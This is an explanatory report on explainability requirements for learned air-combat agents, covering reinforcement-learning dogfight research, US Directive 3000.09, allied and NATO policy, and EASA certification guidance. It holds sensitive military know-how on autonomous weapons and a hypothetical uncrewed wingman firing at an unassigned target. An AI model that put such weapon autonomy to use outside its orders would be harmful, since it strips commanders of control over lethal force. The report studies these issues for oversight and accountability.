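# Explainable AI for autonomous combat aircraft: requirements, methods and open problems

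## Air-combat agents and the people who need them explained

Explainable AI for autonomous combat aircraft is research that tries to give people usable reasons for what an air-combat agent does. An air-combat agent is a program that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres or tactics in a fight, in simulation or in flight. Traditionally, programmers interviewed fighter pilots and scripted rules from their answers. Many newer agents instead learn their behaviour and store it in a neural network, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads a script.

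Learned agents have already flown fighter aircraft in tests, and the US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fight beside crewed ones under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. The people involved with these aircraft need some explanation of why the aircraft act as they do. How much they need to know, and how soon, depends a good deal on their role.

### How an agent learns to fight

Most agents in this field are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Saulières (2025) describes the training loop in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent receives a state, a set of numbers describing the situation, and takes an action. The simulator then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Training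 adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

An agent that chased only the next reward would fly badly, because a good turn may pay off half a minute later. Hence the Q-value: the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, write it as

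$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ a_t\sim\pi(s_t)\right]$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action under consideration, $\pi$ the policy and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the ways the fight might go. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off: at $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

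Q-learning, a popular algorithm for estimating these values, starts from guesses and corrects them after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the action's value suggested by the last step and the agent's previous estimate, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference the agent adds to its estimate. The basic algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, so no table can list them all, and developers use neural networks to approximate the Q-values, the policy or both.

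Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, give a worked case from Brazil. Two simulated F-16s (blue) meet two others (red) head-on, 20 to 60 nautical miles apart, each with a radar and six missiles. The state compares the angles, distance and speeds of each blue–red pair, and of the two blue aircraft with each other. The action is a desired heading and airspeed, which the agent holds for about five seconds. The main part of the reward is geometry:

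$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\frac{\varphi-\theta}{180^{\circ}}$$

The sum runs over all $N$ pairings of a blue aircraft with a red one. In each pair, $\theta$ is the angle between the blue aircraft's nose and the direction to the red one, from 0 to 180 degrees, and $\varphi$ is the same angle seen from the red aircraft. The result approaches +1 when the blue aircraft point at the red ones while the red ones point away, and −1 in the reverse case. A second term adds credit for a speed difference when blue already has the better angle on its nearest opponent. The reward has only these two terms, so it doesn't account for orders, the choice of target or the law. It also omits the chance of a kill, which Dantas and colleagues list as future work.

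Training with the best of four algorithms took six to seven hours on average. Brazilian Air Force pilots then watched recordings and recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training, although nobody had told the agents to cooperate. The result is encouraging, but "mutual support" describes how the flying looked to the pilots. Training had pushed the network towards good angles and speeds, and the recordings don't show what inside the network produced any particular turn.

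Inspecting a neural network does not explain its actions either. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) compares neural networks with older kinds of behaviour model. One of these, the fuzzy tree, holds rules such as "if an enemy is in pursuit and close, perform a jink", which a pilot can read and object to. In a basic neural network, each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually transforms it further, and passes the result on. Training changes only the weights, and the rationale for an action is only implicit in them. In a separate experiment, Dantas and colleagues trained a network to copy a pilot's dive onto a ground target, with seven instrument readings as inputs, layers of 128, 64 and 32 nodes, and three control commands as outputs. Even this small network has roughly 11,500 adjustable numbers, and no single one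 need represent a concept such as "too close".

### Kinds of fight, kinds of control

Within-visual-range combat is the classic dogfight, in which aircraft manoeuvre close to each other and use guns and short-range missiles. In beyond-visual-range combat, aircraft fight at a distance with radar and guided missiles, and knowing where the opponent is matters as much as outflying it.

Agents also differ in how much of the flying they do. Under direct control, the network sets the control surfaces itself. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), for example, the agent flying a simulated F-16 sets the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle at each step, and chooses a missile, the gun, defensive countermeasures or nothing. Under hierarchical control, an upper layer chooses something like a heading or a tactic, and a lower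 layer flies it. The difference matters for explanation because pilots use phrases like "turn to the north" rather than aileron settings like 0.43.

The Brazilian agent goes further in this direction. Its overall controller is a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of tasks, and the learned policy handles only the task of engaging the enemy. Collision avoidance, reactions to threats, formation flight and the return to base are hand-written code. Dantas and colleagues say this kept the system inspectable, which is true of everything except the learned policy. An engineer can see that the engagement task was active at a given moment, but the tree does not show why the network chose a heading.

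Research on such agents has grown fast. Pierron and Lahire, one of whom works for the French fighter manufacturer Dassault Aviation, searched Google Scholar for works with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title and found three from 2017 and 48 from 2023. Of the 22 studies they compare in detail, twelve concern flight within visual range and ten beyond it. Only six have open source code. Several of the others run on WUKONG, a simulator whose developers keep it closed, so outsiders cannot rerun a fight to check an explanation of why an agent turned.

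The simulators also tend to give agents better information about the opponent than a real aircraft would have. Half of the 22 studies model no radar, and some of the rest give the agent the opponent's position and use radar only for locking on and guiding missiles. Militaries classify the performance of their sensors, which limits how realistic open research can make its simulators. The agent that beat a human pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting contest in 2020, also received the opponent's data directly rather than through sensors, according to JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article from a NATO-accredited air power centre. An explanation of such an agent's decision can cite the enemy's exact position, but in a real aircraft that position would come from a noisy radar track and might be wrong.

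Pierron and Lahire list further simplifications. Studies often pit identical aircraft against each other in equal numbers, and many assume near-perfect communication within the team. Training can also be slow. One entrant in the AlphaDogfight Trials needed nearly a month to train its low-level manoeuvring policies. The Brazilian experiment took only hours, but it held altitude constant and used opponents that did not adapt. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may have overfitted to a predictable enemy, and they have not yet tested it with flight hardware.

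Pierron and Lahire find that teams of different types of aircraft remain largely unexplored. For explanation, this is the most awkward gap in the research, because a crewed fighter with an uncrewed wingman is such a team.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is information that tells a person why a system acted, or would act, in a certain way. There is less agreement on the details. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) finds no easily reusable, detailed definition of what makes an autonomous system explainable, and concludes that developers must carefully work out the requirements for each system.

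Researchers broadly agree on some distinctions. An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can read, such as a short list of rules. A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method to an opaque model after training. It might be a sentence, a map of the inputs that mattered, or a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the original. A local explanation covers one decision ("it turned because a missile was closing from the left"), while a global explanation covers behaviour across many situations ("it turns away whenever a missile is inside a certain range").

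Surrogates illustrate the main difficulty, which is that an explanation may not match the policy it describes. A small decision tree might pick the same action as the network 95 times in 100, a percentage called its fidelity. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such a tree is still an approximation, so people who read it are not reading the original policy. The tree has also learned only from the situations in its examples and may fail in new ones. This is a serious weakness in air combat, where opponents have every reason to create new situations.

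People usually want faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a human. They were writing about language software, but Milani and colleagues give the same warning for reinforcement learning, that a plausible explanation not based on the agent's decision process can increase trust without justifying it.

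Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case to show that an explanation can help its users and still be unfaithful. A program highlights the words that supposedly led to its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon do better with this program than without it, because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet every highlight is false as an account of how the program reached its answer. Asking users whether an explanation seems right therefore does not test its faithfulness.

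A better test for this kind of explanation is to remove the inputs identified as important and see whether the decision changes. If an agent supposedly turned away because of a missile, engineers can delete the missile from the simulated state and rerun the moment. The test assumes that inputs contribute independently of one another, which is doubtful in a fight, where a missile's range matters mostly in combination with its direction and speed.

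Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every such test, and prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs. They hold "inherently interpretable" models to the same standard, because that label is a claim that needs checking. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies, and the results may vary with the task and the model.

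Researchers have also done little to test whether explanations are useful to people. Saulières found user studies in 55 of 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning.

### One wingman, three questions

Suppose a crewed fighter and an uncrewed wingman are flying towards two hostile aircraft forty nautical miles away. The pilot has assigned one of them to the wingman. Partway there, the wingman turns away from its target.

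Whether anyone can explain the wingman's behaviour depends partly on who wants to know. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that interpretability only makes sense relative to a particular person or task. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) applies the idea to military systems and distinguishes six roles, including the operators of a system, the "executors" who make decisions based on its output, and the examiners who audit it. The pilot flying beside the wingman, the certifier who has to approve the type for service, and the commander who ordered the mission each have a different question about it.

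The pilot wants to know what the wingman will do next and whether to intervene. If both sides fly at 500 knots, they cover the forty miles in under two and a half minutes, and the pilot has an aircraft to fly meanwhile. The question is forward-looking and about one event. A good answer would be a true statement such as "Evading missile, back on target in 20 seconds", not a full account of the network's reasoning, however accurate. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes a similar distinction between display transparency, a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, and explainability, which looks back at the reasons for an action.

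Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations mainly serve the people who design and repair a system, while those who use it in the field need to be able to predict it. He compares opaque AI to animals in combat roles, whose handlers work with them without being able to fully explain their behaviour. He also worries that calling a system explainable will make it look safer than it is. He seems largely right about the pilot in this scene, who is asking for a prediction with "what will it do next?" A short reason can still improve that prediction. For example, a wingman that is dodging a missile will probably come back, but one that has lost track of its target may not.

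The certifier asks under what conditions the wingman breaks off and abandons its target. This question comes months or years before the flight, so there is time for thousands of simulated engagements. The certifier needs a global explanation that covers turns that have not happened yet, so even a perfect account of one turn hardly helps. An answer would state the conditions for breaking off, with evidence that the statement holds across the situations the aircraft may meet in service. Simulator weaknesses matter most here, because tests against opponents that never adapt provide little evidence of how the wingman will behave against opponents that do. A surrogate that agrees with the policy 95% of the time also leaves the other 5% unexplained.

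The commander asks afterwards whether the wingman stayed within its orders and the law, and may have hours or weeks to find out. Like a local explanation, the question concerns a single past event, but answering it requires judging that event by standards from outside the machine. The JAPCC article concludes that if an aircraft under AI control made a fatal error, the commander who ordered the mission would most probably be responsible. That commander therefore needs a faithful explanation more than anyone else involved. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who relies on a program's stated reasons when assessing whether someone will reoffend, and they call a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome. Such an explanation could also mislead an inquiry into a wingman's conduct.

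The commander would also need more than predictability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, sets out two demands on military AI. It should do what people expect, and its reasons for doing so should be intelligible. A wingman that always broke off in the same circumstances would meet the first demand even if doing so violated its orders.

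The difficulty of answering the commander's question depends on which part of the software started the turn. If the wingman had the Brazilian design and a hand-written threat reaction caused the turn, a log of active branches would show it, and a lawyer could read the rule. If the learned policy produced the turn, the record would contain a state, a heading and perhaps some estimates of future reward. With a reward like the Brazilian one, those estimates would concern angles and speeds, so they might show that turning away was predicted to improve the aircraft's position, but not whether the turn was allowed.

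## What weapons policy asks: US Directive 3000.09 and its counterparts

The commander in the wingman scene needs to know whether the aircraft stayed within its orders and the law. The main US policy on weapon autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The last confirmed version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "explainable" technology but uses the word only once and does not define it.

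Directive 3000.09 sets conditions for developing and using autonomous weapons. It bans no particular weapon, as the Pentagon told reporters when the revised text came out (Breaking Defense, 2023). People have often misread it. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups imagined stockpiles of killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought autonomous weapons were forbidden.

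### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A pilot could therefore send a semi-autonomous wingman after a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not after any aircraft of a given model that it finds.

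The distinction matters because autonomous weapons generally need a senior review. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place. Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

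- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and select only materiel (equipment rather than people) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again against materiel only;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

A wingman that can attack only the aircraft its pilot has selected would not need the review. If it could also choose its own targets, it would need one, even if pilots rarely used that mode. Shooting down a missile aimed at the crewed fighter might fall under the second exemption. It is less clear whether shooting down an enemy jet with a pilot inside would, because the directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "materiel".

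Classification can also depend on how crews use a weapon, so missiles with identical hardware might fall into different categories. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews' tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets the crews chose.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures come to "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive requires further testing after changes, but it doesn't define "substantially", and the threshold is hard to apply to learned agents. Reviewers can read the changed lines in an edited script, but retraining a network can shift thousands of weights at once, and nobody can tell from the weights whether the tactics have changed.

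Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's general design requirements. Outsiders can't tell how often any of this happens. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon will not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

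Lawyers must separately review both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for consistency with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Many other countries do this under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty the United States has not ratified. A legal review considers whether forces could lawfully use the weapon in its intended role, but it can't settle whether a particular attack years later will be lawful.

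### Judgment, explanation and the operator's display

The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A programme has to support this with testing, training and doctrine. The weapon must work as anticipated against enemies who adapt. It must also finish engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator.

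The directive doesn't define "appropriate" in its glossary or require a person to approve each shot. The reviewers check that the design allows human judgment in both planning and use, so a commander might exercise much of that judgment before take-off by choosing the area, the targets and the time limit. The popular phrase "human in the loop", which isn't in the directive, suggests closer supervision than the text requires.

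The directive's clause on explanation, part of a list of design features, requires technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The wording is "explainable by" personnel, not "explainable to" them, and the clause doesn't mention individual decisions. A programme could therefore argue that it complies because its engineers can describe how they trained the network and with what data, even if nobody can explain why the aircraft made a particular turn.

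The directive also does not specify who the relevant personnel are. They could be engineers, pilots, lawyers or commanders. The amount of explanation should be "appropriate" to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so an armed jet presumably needs more than a jammer, but the directive does not specify how much more. If a decision tree matches the aircraft's control policy 95% of the time, a programme manager can't tell from the directive whether that is good enough.

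The directive also leaves unclear who checks that a system is explainable. Officials must verify one list of items before development and another before fielding, but neither list repeats the word "explainable". The nearest item is consistency with the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in February 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The directive tells the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements", so any threshold for explanation would have to come from their work.

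The directive is firmer about the operator's display, which must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they perform and which the system performs. The display must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and officials must verify all of this before fielding. However, a display that read "evading" would arguably satisfy the feedback requirement without showing the pilot why the aircraft was evading or for how long it would continue.

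The directive is strongest on testing. It requires programmes to test whether the AI is robust, to confirm that they can reprogram it rapidly, and to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. The unprompted cooperation of the Brazilian agents would be a benign example. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI, which is true in the sense that it doesn't set out detailed methods. It also has no comparable requirement to test whether an explanation is faithful.

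### The directive's standing in late 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plans for autonomous forces as of December 2 without mentioning a new version, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. An analyst in Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the executive branch can have such directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without asking Congress.

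The presidential memorandum calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It doesn't mention explainability or transparency. The closest term is "controllability", the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. People can do this without knowing why the system acted as it did. The updated directive must be consistent with this policy, but its drafters could keep or drop the clause on explainable technology without contradicting the memorandum.

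Critics have focused on the speed of the rewrite. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that a 90-day rewrite raised serious questions about whether anyone had analysed the risks, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. According to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*, a Pentagon official expects policy to distinguish between levels of risk and to change more often than before.

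The dispute over definitions is partly about the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. A House committee's defence bill for 2027 would also extend the directive to mission-planning software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The wider definitions have a good case, because if a program recommends a target and a pilot accepts it within seconds, the wingman that attacks is formally semi-autonomous even though software did most of the choosing.

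The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its draft, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require human supervision, ways to intervene, fail-safes for manual control and adequate monitoring data. The draft would also write the existing review process into law, set up a repository of failures and near misses, and require programmes to keep records of target selection "data and logic".

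That last requirement could do more for explanation than anything in the 2023 directive, because it concerns particular choices of target. Its value would depend on what counts as logic. The record could name a scripted rule, but for a neural network it might be a complete but unreadable list of inputs and weights. The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, in a year when the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

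Meanwhile the administration has pushed for speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates three memoranda on the subject to January 9. The new AI strategy of the Pentagon, whose secondary name is the Department of War, includes a lead project called Agent Network to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes (Department of War, 2026). In February the Pentagon rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had placed on its products. The company had refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

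The most concrete changes concern weapons that shoot down drones. A September memo requires reviewers to treat delays in approving such weapons as operational risks. It also aims to cut one kind of software approval from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected memo in November directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). These rules don't cover combat jets. If the Pentagon extended them, delaying a wingman's approval to get a better account of its behaviour would be recorded as a risk, while the risk of approving it too soon might go unrecorded.

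### Britain, NATO and the UN talks

US allies use similar language. Britain's rules for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, call for "appropriate human oversight". The policy behind them, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to meaningful human control, exercised through human involvement that suits the context. An article on command responsibility in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, compares the allies' positions.

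The British policy also has a principle of "understanding", which requires relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. It makes the means of achieving this an explicit part of system design. As written, the principle is stronger than the American clause because it covers outputs, such as a wingman's decision to turn, and could require people other than the engineers to understand them. Like the American clause, it does not specify who is relevant or how much understanding is appropriate.

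In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for AI, including clear human responsibility and "explainability and traceability". The explainability principle commits members to AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent, with checks by NATO or national authorities. It doesn't specify who should understand the system, and it leaves the tests to those authorities. The aircraft in a multinational squadron could therefore all meet the principle even if each country provides a different amount of explanation.

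The UN talks take place in a consensus-based group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control", The Cove reports. A draft circulated by the group's chair that year used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments met again in Geneva in March 2026, still without a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. "Control" sounds stricter than "judgment", but neither word specifies what a person must know about a machine's reasons before exercising it, so the disagreement matters less for explanation than it might seem.

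### Does a commander need an explanation?

None of these texts spells out why a commander would need one. The argument from command responsibility does, and it has five steps:

1. A commander who orders an attack is responsible for it, and cannot pass that responsibility to a machine.
2. To bear the responsibility, the commander must be able to judge whether an attack is lawful, beforehand in order to authorise it and afterwards in order to report and correct mistakes.
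3. Lawfulness depends on more than the result. An aircraft might destroy a military target by luck, after an attack on something that nobody had properly identified.
4. If a learned policy makes part of the choice, the commander can't see what it responded to.
5. The commander therefore needs a faithful explanation of the policy's choices.

The first step has wide support, and states in the UN talks endorsed it in 2019, but JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the law on who answers for a wrongful killing has not caught up. Command responsibility in the strict legal sense makes superiors liable for crimes they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A machine can't commit a crime, so with an autonomous aircraft the issue is usually the commander's own decision to send it.

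Courts judge a commander's decision by the information available at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway, because the danger as it appeared to him could justify the decision, even if he was wrong. By that standard, a commander who sends out an autonomous aircraft must have good grounds to expect it to behave lawfully. Test results could provide such grounds, as could knowing why the aircraft's neural network selects particular actions.

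Some argue that predictability and tested limits are enough, without an explanation of how the system decides. Wood's comparison with combat animals supports this view, as does much of Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing and limits on time and area. Commanders already use guided missiles without knowing how the seeker tells a tank from a truck. They rely on trials and rules about where to fire.

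The reply is persuasive before an attack, provided that the tests resemble the fight. But suppose that in every test where the wingman broke off, a missile was approaching and the radar had also lost the target. Engineers might predict that the wingman breaks off to evade missiles, when it actually does so whenever it loses the radar track. An enemy with a good jammer would soon discover this. A faithful global explanation could expose the mistake, though here it would support prediction rather than replace it. Limits also leave a gap. A geographic boundary keeps a weapon inside an area but doesn't determine how it should respond to an airliner that strays in.

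Predictability helps much less after an attack. Suppose an aircraft with an excellent test record shoots at the wrong target. The record shows that this was unlikely, but the commander needs evidence about causes to find out why it happened and whether to ground the other aircraft with the same software.

Another objection is that people don't give us such evidence either. Pilots explain their choices after a flight, but their accounts can be sincere and wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, yet none gave its position as a reason. A pilot who turned too early may likewise invent a sensible reason without realising it.

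This objection defeats any demand that machines explain themselves perfectly before anyone may use them. It doesn't justify unfaithful explanations, because investigators can also question a pilot, compare the pilot's account with recordings and other witnesses, and hold the pilot responsible. An aircraft can't be held responsible, so more of the blame may fall on the commander. But the machine is easier to investigate in one respect. If its software and inputs were saved, engineers can rerun the decision with one input changed, which nobody can do with a pilot's memory.

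### The wingman under these rules

The wingman that turned away from its assigned target needs no senior review if it can attack only assigned targets. Turning away isn't a use of force, so little in the directive restricts it. The directive may even require the turn. For example, if the target had left the authorised area, the wingman would have to stop the engagement or get more input from an operator.

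The commander can deal with most of this through tested limits and a log. If the log shows that the area limit triggered the turn, the wingman followed its orders. If the learned policy turned for some other reason, the pilot may have lost support at a bad moment, and the squadron needs to know how often that will happen, which more tests could measure. An explanation would help engineers choose which situations to test.

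The wingman might instead fire at the second hostile aircraft, which the pilot had not assigned. Under the directive, this would be an unintended engagement if neither the pilot nor the commander meant to target that aircraft. The attack might still be lawful, since both aircraft were hostile, but it would be a serious failure, and the same error could later lead the wingman to fire at a friendly aircraft.

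A hard rule that the wingman may fire only at its assigned target does not fully prevent attacks on the wrong aircraft, because a radar tracker can confuse two aircraft that fly close together and swap their labels. The wingman would then shoot the wrong aircraft while its software recorded an attack on the right one. A human pilot could make the same mistake and honestly tell the inquiry that it was the assigned jet.

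Engineers could investigate by restoring the saved moment, switching the two labels and running the software again. If the wingman now attacked the other aircraft, they should look at the tracker. If it still attacked the same aircraft, something in the policy favoured that target, and the commander would have reason to ground every wingman with that software. None of these weapons policies explicitly requires a programme to make such a rerun possible. The Senate draft comes closest, but only if its records of "data and logic" include the raw sensor tracks and the exact version of the network used on the flight.

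## What certifiers ask: European guidance on machine learning in aircraft

Weapons policy governs when an armed aircraft may use force. Different officials decide whether the aircraft is airworthy, meaning fit to fly. Certification is their formal finding that a design meets a set of safety requirements. The manufacturer supplies the evidence, and the officials check it before the aircraft enters service.

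The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued some of the most detailed public guidance on certifying machine learning. EASA regulates civil aviation and has no authority over military aircraft. Its guidance is still useful here because it covers explanation in far more depth than Directive 3000.09, including what a system must record so that investigators can reconstruct its behaviour.

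### Why learned software strains certification

Certifiers judge conventional flight software largely by how its developers built it. Under DO-178C, the main civil standard, developers break each requirement for the aircraft into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for them. For all but the least critical software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to its requirement. Tracing backward catches code that no requirement calls for. Tests must also run every line, and for the most critical software they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome.

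These checks reveal little about a neural network, even when it passes them. The code that runs the network is short and easy to trace, but its behaviour comes from the weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. One simulated flight can run nearly every line of the code, which might be enough for a coverage report to show 100%. EASA (2026) acknowledges in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that developers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking system requirements down into requirements for each part.

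The obvious alternative is to test the finished network for a very long time. Suppose failures occur at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per flight hour. The chance of flying $T$ hours without a failure is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per 100,000 hours, testers need a failure-free run so long that an aircraft with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

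$$e^{-\lambda T}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T\ge\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{10^{-5}}=300{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

One aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years. If the testers plan to allow one failure, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours. The target is modest compared with that for large airliners, where the acceptable rate of a catastrophic failure condition under civil guidance is about one per billion flight hours. Showing that rate in this way would take three billion failure-free hours.

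Simulators can run thousands of fights at once, so 300,000 simulated hours is feasible. But the result applies to service only if the simulator produces the same situations about as often as real combat does. A constant failure rate is also a doubtful assumption in war, since an enemy who finds a weakness will use it again. Strictly speaking, retraining the network also resets the count of hours to zero.

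EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the training. Developers have to show that their data or scenarios are correct and representative, that the network performs well on new cases, and that it is robust to small disturbances. They must also declare an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft, reports that the agency treats this domain as a "proxy" for traceability, because the developer can't trace an output to a rule but can show that it occurred within the declared limits.

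### How much authority the system has

EASA's main guidance on machine learning is a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper classifies systems by how much authority people hand over to them, and EASA expects the need for explanation during operation to vary with that level of authority.

| Level | Who decides and acts | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with the system improving what they perceive | Nothing beyond existing display rules |
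| 1B | The person, with the system helping to choose | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | The system does preset tasks, and the person oversees it and can override it | Enough to cooperate |
| 2B | The person and system share a goal and can reallocate tasks, still under the person's oversight | Enough to negotiate a common plan |
| 3A | The system, with a person able to step in | Enough to know when to override |
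| 3B | The system, unsupervised | Nothing, because there is no user |

A newer Level 0 covers background analysis with no direct link to users or decisions.

The wingman that turned away from its target is hard to classify, but it is probably closer to EASA's example of Level 3A, in which one person on the ground manages several drones, than to Level 2. Its pilot assigned the target and might be able to call it back, which suggests Level 2. But Level 2 assumes that the person keeps full oversight, and a pilot who is also fighting can hardly do that.

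The last row of the table applies only to explanations during operation. EASA expects engineers, certifiers and investigators to need explanations at every level from 1 to 3, so someone will still need to find out what went wrong when a system has no user.

Development assurance levels form a separate scale, based on how serious a failure would be, with level A for the most critical functions. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, the limit was level D. EASA left reinforcement learning for the next issue of the guidance. A civil applicant with a policy like the Brazilian one would therefore have found no detailed route to approval in this guidance, however good the explanations were.

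### Explanations for engineers and investigators

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. EASA says that people who develop, approve or investigate a system want detailed knowledge of its inner workings, while those who use it in operation want information that helps with the task at hand.

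This division suits the certifier and the pilot in the wingman scene, but not entirely the commander. The safety investigations in EASA's guidance are meant to prevent further accidents, not to establish who was responsible, while a commander may have to do both.

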